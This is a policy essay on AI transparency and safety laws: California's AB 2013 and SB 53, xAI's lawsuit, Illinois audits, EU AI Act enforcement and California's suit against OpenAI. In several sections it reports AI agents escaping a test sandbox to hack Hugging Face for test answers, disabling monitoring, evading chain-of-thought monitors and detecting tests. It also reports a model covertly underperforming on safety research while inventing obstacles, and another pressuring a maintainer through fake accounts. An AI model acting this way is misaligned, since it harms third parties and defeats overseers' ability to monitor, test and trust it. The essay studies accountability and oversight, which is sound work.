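Shen and colleagues describe three "fallacies" in data transparency policy. One is weak enforcement. Another is that the required information often can't serve the law's purpose even when a company supplies it honestly. An author who wants to know whether a model was trained on her novel needs to be able to ask and get a yes or no. They call this membership access, and no current policy requires it. She can't find out by questioning the model either, since a model can memorize a text without ever repeating it.

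The third fallacy is assuming that disclosure changes what companies do. Shen and colleagues cite food labels, the usual model for AI transparency, as a warning about the whole approach. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped checking products at random.

The twelve topics also leave out the facts that matter most for catastrophic risk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical and biological misuse, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has done so. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether and why they cleaned their data but, as Johnston points out, not whether the data contains information about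 biological weapons or how they filtered it.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that the state was taking its property without compensation and compelling it to speak, and that the law was too vague to follow. The next day it published a short statement that, by its own account, gave away no secrets.

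On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to suspend the law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) covers the ruling in full. On trade secrets, xAI conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" and never showed that its own datasets were unusual. The judge criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). On vagueness, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with no apparent difficulty.

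xAI's speech claim came closest to succeeding. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, meaning information that helps customers compare products, so California had to pass only a moderately strict test. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on that point, but that wasn't enough to suspend the law.

xAI did win the right to sue. Bernal found that its partial statement, together with California's refusal to rule out enforcement, put it at credible risk of legal action. That hints that a thin statement might break the law, though he didn't decide the question.

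According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. Nine days before the hearing, the court had blocked California's climate-risk reporting requirement as probable compelled speech. *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that if the judges apply the strictest First Amendment test, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the training-data law, called xAI's chance of winning "probably pretty low".

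Winning may also make AB 2013 harder for California to enforce. The state's lawyers argue that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a secret it would have to publish. After stressing how little the law asks for, the state would find it harder to claim later that OpenAI's five paragraphs are too few.

### The same companies on a European form

The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data, but the European Commission issued a template for it. OpenAI's two answers to roughly the same question make a useful comparison. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, the company disclosed that it had trained this particular model on:

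- more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video
- text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages
- pages gathered by its own crawler, GPTBot
- synthetic data from three named earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

None of this is in its California statement. Anthropic (2026) also disclosed more in its European summary for Claude Opus 5, which names its crawler and gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026. It had earlier told Californians that such dates varied by model.

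The European law also carries a much larger penalty, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so the form might not be the only reason for the better disclosure. But the same penalty applies to every field on the form, and OpenAI's answers varied widely. It gave facts in the fields for size ranges and crawler names, but returned to its earlier style in the fields that left room for prose. Under "most relevant domain names crawled", it listed only categories such as "legal and government resources". When asked whether it had signed commercial licenses with rightsholders, it ticked "Other" instead of yes or no.

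OpenAI ticked the top range for all four types of data. Because that range has no upper limit, readers will learn less from it with each new model.

Specific answers at least let readers spot inconsistencies. OpenAI told California that its data collection began in about 2018, but its European form dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as older pages from an archive, but nobody could have spotted the mismatch if both answers had been "on an ongoing basis".

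### What companies disclosed before the laws applied

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop comes from new scoring criteria and from newly added companies with low scores, such as xAI, which shared last place with 14. But some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

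Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. They disclosed more about tests of their models' capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, though that overlap affects how much any score means.

Signatories of the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, but this is weak evidence for the Code. It was only months old, and Wan and colleagues trace most of the gap to matters such as usage policies, which have little to do with severe risk. Companies willing to sign may also have already been more open. Mistral lost more than two-thirds of its 2024 score even though it signed the full Code, while Meta, which refused to sign, lost half.

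Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. We would expect this clustering if standing out in either direction hurt a company.

### The reports on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's reports on its GPT-6 Astra model, released on 3 September 2026, are far more candid than its account of the model's training data. OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for signs of bad intent in a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The most unflattering finding is that models of Astra's class "could evade our CoT monitors under adversarial conditions", which OpenAI admitted in the system card and again in a separate document, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

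OpenAI noted that the finding came mostly from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no sign of the model hiding messages inside ordinary text, and it found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Details like these let critics challenge the company's account. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts most of OpenAI's main claims about the model, including that it reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but questions its explanation that the loss of monitorability had little to do with a new technique in the model's design.

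Astra could also often detect when it was being tested. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which had early access, concluded that this made its own tests somewhat useless.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. It measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. By publishing the 48% figure, OpenAI admitted a problem with a model it had been selling, although it did so while introducing the replacement. The 0% is harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. OpenAI also specified that Sol ran "without production safeguards" but didn't make clear whether Astra did.

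| What came out about GPT-6 Astra | Does SB 53 require it? | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| It reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold | Yes, as the result of an assessment under OpenAI's framework | Names the threshold and admits crossing it |
| It could evade monitors | In summary, if the framework covers that test | Gives the conditions and the limits of the evidence |
| Apollo doubted its own tests | No; OpenAI need only report the extent of Apollo's involvement | Gives the reason for the doubt |
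| It never exceeded its target, against 48% for Sol | Only if the framework covers that test | Two rates from a test OpenAI designed |

On a plain reading, OpenAI could have met its duty with a few sentences on the first row and a line recording that outsiders had taken part. Liability probably explains much of the difference in detail between its system card and its training-data statement. Naming a dataset can give a copyright owner evidence for a lawsuit, while a finding about monitors has no obvious plaintiff. AI researchers also expect system cards to contain test results and notice when they are missing.

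### Admissions that no law required

Two of the most candid disclosures of 2026 came after the models had been tested or released, in documents that the statutes don't mention.

In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as making models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and the company didn't find the exact cause. It partly defended the model, noting that many of the tasks involved work like teaching models to evade monitors, where an open refusal would arguably have been right.

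This disclosure is candid. It includes numbers, a comparison with an older model and an admission that the company's safeguards failed. It appeared two months after the release, whereas SB 53 requires its public report at release. OpenAI might have had to report the behavior as a critical safety incident, but only if it judged the added risk to be material, and that report would not have been public.

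Anthropic made its admission a month earlier, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute reported that no harm resulted, so the episode falls well short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

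OpenAI's disclosure is stronger evidence of willingness to disclose than Anthropic's. The institute had run the test and published its own investigation in October, so Anthropic could not have kept the incident private for long and had good reason to give its own account. OpenAI found its problem on internal research tasks that outsiders never see, so nobody outside the company could have noticed if it had said nothing. Other developers could have kept similar findings private in the same way, so two published admissions can't show how common such findings are.

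## Whether enforcement rewards or punishes candid disclosure

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published bad news that no law required them to disclose. Other developers will decide whether to do the same partly based on how officials respond. Candor becomes the safer course if officials pursue companies that hide problems or write vaguely. But if officials use the most candid reports to sue the companies that wrote them, lawyers at other companies will advise writing less.

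### A dispute over what OpenAI had promised

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It announced in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first model it would treat as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish.

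OpenAI was being cautious. It runs three kinds of hacking test, each with a threshold: competition puzzles for professionals, attacks on weaknesses in real web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, which OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out.

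According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework calls for tighter security and safeguards against misuse when a model is rated High, and for OpenAI to help other cybersecurity teams defend themselves. OpenAI is also supposed to protect against the model acting deceptively or unpredictably when OpenAI's researchers use it heavily. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without that last protection and therefore violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

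OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company argued that the extra protection applies only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had explained its reading in the system card. It had also concluded from proxy tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, though it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this.

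Critics rejected this explanation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before a release.

Ambiguity is an unusually good defense under SB 53. The law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not breaches of a framework, so a developer accused of a breach needs to show that its framework, which it wrote itself, never required what it didn't do. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule. OpenAI also put its interpretation in a system card instead of the framework. If that interpretation narrowed the original promise, it was arguably a material change,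 and SB 53 requires developers to publish the changed framework with a justification.

California's Attorney General has not settled the argument. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement seems to have followed. That doesn't clear OpenAI, but other developers can see that it called its own wording ambiguous and has so far faced no public penalty.

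They may also notice that The Midas Project based its allegation on OpenAI's own announcement that it was treating the model as High. The evidence was uncertain enough that OpenAI could probably have defended a lower rating. The framework would then have required no extra protection, and OpenAI's critics would have had little to allege. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

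In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test on two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw, got out, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they accessed five customers' datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the purpose of the break-in was to get the answers to the test.

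OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. In a report published on 26 August, it acknowledged that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. METR, an independent evaluator, published its own investigation in August.

California said none of this met its threshold for a mandatory incident report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That fits the text of the Act, which makes a loss of control reportable if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt. Calvin told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the incident "actually harmed a third party", but the harm was to a company's computers and data, and nothing suggests it came near the $1 billion that would make it a catastrophe.

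The category for models that deceive their own developer could arguably have applied. It exempts behavior that a test was designed to provoke, but OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, not escape. Even so, OpenAI itself would have judged whether the added risk was material.

In late amendments to SB 53 in September 2025, legislators narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident by limiting certain categories "to those that actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports, for example, that the final version dropped the duty to report code theft unless it caused physical harm. The signed Act attaches an injury condition to both theft of model weights and loss of control, so legislators almost certainly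 narrowed loss of control in the same way. Without that condition, OpenAI would probably have had to report that hundreds of its agents had escaped. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the tech industry.

The same amendments moved risk assessments of internally used models from the public documents to confidential summaries for state officials. One of the two models was unreleased, so under the earlier text the public might have been able to read OpenAI's assessment of that model's risks before the break-in.

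Senator Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, the stronger bill he vetoed in 2024. But even the wider definition in SB 53 would have done little for the public, since incident reports are confidential. It also couldn't have made OpenAI report sooner, because the deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI didn't notice this one. By announcing the break-in, OpenAI told the public more than the law would have required under either wording.

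The break-in also revived the argument over the framework. OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" of any model that reached "Critical", the level above High, until it had specified suitable safeguards. Several safety experts told Nolan that the July models appeared to qualify as Critical. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading of the definition supported that view but saw room for dispute. The definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws these agents used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. The first model it publicly placed at that level was GPT-6 Astra, in September.

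This time, though, OpenAI's explanation from February worked against it. OpenAI had said that the extra protection depended on long-range autonomy, and these agents had operated for days. Johnston asked, "so where are the safeguards now". When a company clarifies a vague promise to escape one accusation, it gives its critics a clearer standard to apply to its next model.

### What California sued over

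California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions, which let the state act against interference with rights that a whole community shares.

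Bonta did not bring the case under SB 53. The law could still matter, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state base a claim on a violation of another statute. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards, and SB 53 forbids conduct similar to both.

The older laws suit the state better than SB 53 does. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Bonta would have to connect OpenAI's assurances to the possibility of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI could invoke the good-faith exception. SB 53's only remedy for these violations is a fine. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return money it obtained improperly and surrender profits. That law's penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant,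 but 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum for a single violation, and California courts have sometimes counted violations by how many people a misleading message reached.

OpenAI's own statements are both the alleged deception and evidence of it. OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments while, according to Bonta, it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The argument resembles the securities rule against describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. It also gives developers a reason to avoid boilerplate, because it challenges claims like "robust monitoring," the kind that critics thought nobody could disprove.

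The state's lawyers rely heavily on OpenAI's admissions as evidence. The table groups those admissions by whether outsiders would probably have learned the facts anyway.

| Fact | How it came out | Would it have surfaced without OpenAI? | Its role in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face told OpenAI, which announced it on 21 July | Almost certainly | The central event |
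| OpenAI hadn't noticed until then | OpenAI's own account | Perhaps, from Hugging Face | Evidence of gaps in monitoring |
| Agents compromised OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's August report | Probably not | Evidence that the break-in wasn't isolated |
| Agents inside OpenAI suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | OpenAI's October disclosure | Probably not | Evidence that models evade supervision |
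| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI told the Attorney General's office | Only if the state demanded it | Evidence of scale, and of missing disclosure |

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites research OpenAI published in November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state also uses OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks against the company, arguing that they show the attack was foreseeable.

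That would discourage any company from publishing such research. But the most damaging part of the case is what OpenAI left out. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. Bonta accuses it of refusing to give investigators details of the rest, and of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If a court accepts that this gap misled the public, a company that discloses a third of its incidents will have more to fear than one that discloses them all.

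OpenAI contests these allegations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He called the company's response to the break-in "extensive and transparent" and cited the technical and independent reports it had published. In effect, he argued that the state had targeted the developer that disclosed the most.

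Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday had already joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois responded to the new reports on the break-in by asking leading developers to agree on a framework for pacing AI development, according to a press release on the California Senate website. OpenAI had asked California in August to extend SB 53 to this kind of conduct.

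### The European Commission's plans

The European Commission may soon use the enforcement powers it gained on 2 August 2026. According to Reuters (December 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. That defense looks weaker for OpenAI than it otherwise might, because one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was already on the market.

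Here too, officials seem to be starting with the companies that told the public what had happened. But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code of Practice, which requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. An attack on another company would probably qualify. If they kept that commitment, the Commission would have learned of the incidents even if the companies had said nothing publicly. The Code says a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't prevent officials from opening an investigation after reading one.

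### How much the fines matter

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is very small for most of the companies it covers. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares the two limits for a company at SB 53's revenue threshold, a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue, and Google's parent, Alphabet, based on its 2024 accounts.

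| Annual revenue | SB 53 maximum for one violation, as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn that sum | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | €15 million |
| $20 billion (invented) | 0.005% | 26 minutes | $600 million |
| $350 billion (Alphabet) | 0.0003% | 90 seconds | $10.5 billion |

Fines for repeated violations would add up slowly. If all of OpenAI's 80-odd incidents had been reportable and California had fined it the maximum for each, the total would have been a little over $80 million, or 0.4% of the hypothetical developer's revenue. Bad press or a delayed model could easily cost a company of that size more.

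Europe's maximum fine is large enough to change a company's behavior if the company thinks the Commission might impose it. The AI Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's questions, so a provider that OpenAI's critics would call evasive could be fined for the evasion itself. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, and neither it nor California appears to have fined anyone under these rules yet.

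California's most credible threat is therefore the Unfair Competition Law. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could slow the company more than any fine under SB 53. But a general consumer law that predates frontier AI by decades gives developers little guidance on what they should disclose, so a cautious company might publish fewer assurances without publishing more findings.

### Did candor put OpenAI in court?

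A developer could conclude from 2026 that whoever admits the most gets pursued first. OpenAI published a long account of its worst failure, and California sued it. The two companies the Commission reportedly plans to investigate both disclosed escapes. If Pusateri is right that every major lab has the same problem, other labs may have avoided attention by keeping quiet.

This conclusion is mostly wrong for the Hugging Face break-in. The victim found it and told OpenAI, so OpenAI could choose the wording and timing of its disclosure but not whether the story came out. Anthropic couldn't have kept its incident quiet for long either, because the UK AI Security Institute had run the test. If either company had said nothing, officials would have had both the harm and a cover-up to investigate, much as happened with Google's Google+ bug.

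The worry is more justified when a problem harms nobody outside the company. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed that its agents had disabled monitoring, no one else would have known, and the state now cites that disclosure against the company. A developer that finds a similar problem can stay silent at little risk to itself, especially if it has made no specific promises about monitoring. At most, SB 53 would require it to describe the danger in a confidential summary to state officials.

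OpenAI kept disclosing problems after the state began investigating. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and issued a subpoena on the 30th. OpenAI published its findings about disabled monitoring in October and about Astra's covert underperformance on 4 November, 12 days before the suit. The company may have wanted to show cooperation, or its researchers may simply have had work ready to publish. Its disclosures over the next year, and those of competitors that have watched the case, will be better evidence of how enforcement affects candor, because their lawyers can now read a complaint that uses a developer's published research against it.

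## Whether outside checks and finer rules would change what developers write

California's suit against OpenAI could lead lawyers at other companies to cut anything a prosecutor might quote from their documents. They gain less from such cuts if an auditor can see what a document leaves out, or if a standard specifies what it must contain.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, gives the fullest statement of a position roughly midway between the two cases. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench bad policies if they regulate AI too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, and Singer and colleagues write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They think the result depends on choices California is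 making now, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials sort incident reports.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is more cautious. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. His argument supports the current laws but also counts against some ways of tightening them.

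If SB 53 exists to gather evidence, boilerplate is a bigger problem than it would be under an ordinary safety law. A vague framework might still restrain a company a little, but it gives legislators almost nothing to learn from.

### Audits, starting in Illinois

Readers of a safety framework can't see whether the company follows it, and Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and most of it copies SB 53. But from 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

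The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the whole text of the bill in May, sets rules for outside audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can keep them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the Act's requirements and the developer's reasons for it. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

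Developers could gain more from candor if their claims were audited. Grossman's argument that a company's silence reveals its weaknesses failed for AI because buyers can't check most of what a developer claims. A precise score is easier to believe if an auditor has compared it with the test logs, so a developer with good results has more reason to publish them.

Audits can discourage developers from making detailed commitments if they measure each company against its own promises. Illinois requires developers to undergo audits that confirm compliance with "their own standards", in the words of NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Suppose one company promises a single test and another promises twenty, and each test independently has a 95% chance of being carried out exactly as described. The first company has a 95% chance of an audit with no deviations,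 while the second has about a 36% chance (0.95^20), although it does far more testing. Auditors can excuse small slips because their reports cover only material deviations, but a lawyer who expects an annual audit still has one more reason to promise less.

This objection is strong but incomplete. The May text requires the auditor to check compliance with the entire section containing the framework duty, and that section also bans materially misleading statements. A developer could therefore keep the promises in an easy framework and still fail the audit for making a false claim about its results.

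Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed something more demanding six months before Pritzker signed the law.

| | Illinois law | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the Act, including the company's own framework | The company's safety claims, and its practices against its policies, the law and the industry's best practice |
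| Access | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Can extend to the inside of the model, training processes, governance records and staff interviews |
| Timing | Once a year | Periodic reviews, extra ones after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring |
| Payment | By the developer, whatever the result | Research into ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit |

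Measuring a company against the industry's best practice largely answers the objection about weak standards, because a developer that promises one test would look bad beside rivals that run twenty. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of validating the company's. They define four levels of assurance. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two aren't yet feasible. The level they recommend as a starting point matches the best current practice.

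Outside checks today can be quite limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

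Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access matters by giving simulated auditors varying amounts of computing power, questions they could ask a model, and access to its internal calculations. When the auditor had to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, extra questions and computing power helped more than access to the internal calculations. That access was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to work out whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or swapped in its answer to a different question. The models in both tasks were tiny, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. But if the pattern holds, a company could let auditors ask more questions instead of giving them internal access for some purposes, though this substitute would be weakest for catching a dishonest company.

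The Illinois text grants access to "materials" and doesn't mention running tests on the model. An auditor could argue that such tests are reasonably necessary, and a developer could disagree.

Companies with more than $500 million in revenue should be able to afford the fees. Skilled people are harder to find, because an auditor needs experts in frontier AI who don't work for the companies it audits, and Illinois allowed about 18 months to find them. If there are only a few auditing firms, each will depend on a handful of clients. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They warn that without high standards, auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

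The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so Illinois may in effect set the rule for developers everywhere.

### A list of every changed promise

Zhu's study found that developers failed to fully announce about two-thirds of the material changes to their safety frameworks. Laws in California, New York and Illinois do little to prevent this. They require a developer to publish a justification for a material change, but a developer can publish one sentence about "evolving threat models" to cover twenty changes.

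Legislators could instead require one entry for each altered commitment, giving the old wording, the new wording, the reason, and whether the change strengthens, weakens, moves or removes the commitment. The EU Code already requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework has changed, though its main readers are officials. Writing the entries would take little work. Anthropic's largest revision made 86 material changes, and its staff could have listed them in a few days at most, since they had written both versions.

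A marked-up copy takes even less work to produce and sounds more honest, because nobody has to decide what to include. But it gives every edit the same prominence, so a reader could easily miss a change from "we will pause" to "we will consider pausing" among 300 corrections of style. The effects of a changed definition are even harder to spot. If a company raises the number of deaths that counts as "catastrophic" from 50 to 5,000, the marked-up copy might show one altered figure on page 3 and no marks on the fifteen later promises about catastrophic risk that the change weakens.

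A list has the opposite flaw, because the company decides what goes on it and how to label each change. A developer that replaces a numerical threshold with a broader description could call the new version stronger, since it covers more cases, or weaker, since nobody can test it. Publishing both documents would let outsiders check the list against the marked-up text. A law could also let a weakening take effect only if the developer lists it, so that the old promise otherwise stays enforceable. Companies might then list even trivial edits to be safe, but requiring them to put weakenings first would partly fix that.

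Illinois has come close to this by accident. Its auditor must check whether developers meet their duty to justify material changes, and could point out any changes left out of the justification.

A less obvious drawback of publicly recording every weakened commitment is that it penalizes developers that promise a lot, since only companies that made commitments can be embarrassed by weakening them. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's policy suggests that companies learn this quickly, and a new developer advised by a careful lawyer might write a framework with no commitments to weaken.

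### Standards the companies don't write

An audit or a change list can hold a company to what it wrote, but neither makes two companies' disclosures comparable. Accounting solved a similar problem by having an outside body define the terms. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes the rules and the SEC treats them as authoritative, so a company can't choose its own meaning of "revenue".

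AI test scores have no such agreed meaning. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt. A company that allows one attempt per question will report a score of about 50 out of 100. A company that allows three, and counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, will report about 88, because the chance of failing three times in a row is 12.5%. Both companies are reporting honestly, but a reader comparing the scores will think the second company's model is far more dangerous. The company that tests more carefully therefore looks worse, as do colleges that search hard for crime.

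A standard could fix how many attempts to allow, whether to switch off safeguards, and how to choose the human experts for comparison. Companies would lose most of their freedom over how they present results. Most of the penalty for being specific would also disappear, because rivals would have to report on the same basis.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) recommends letting federal agencies start formal standard-setting that draws on practices the industry has already adopted, and hold companies to the results. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. The nonprofit could strip bad auditors of their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Because it would govern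 how auditors check rather than what developers must report, it would complement an accounting-style board, not replace it.

California has gone furthest in principle. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state published recommendations that it should set baseline standards itself, "not companies themselves". The September laws deal mainly with who may check AI systems, but under the recommendations developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.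 Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what to do with the recommendations.

Bailey's point about speed is the main objection. It is a reason not to write particular benchmarks and danger thresholds into the rules, but conventions for counting attempts and reporting safeguards should last much longer. A board can also revise those conventions without a new statute.

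Finding independent people to write the rules may be harder. Several contributors to the Carnegie report changed jobs around the time it was published. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved to Anthropic, Dean Ball to OpenAI, and Michael Chen to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves weren't improper, but they show how few people understand both the technology and the law, and how easily developers can hire them. Accounting, by contrast, has thousands of practitioners who work for neither the companies nor the regulator.

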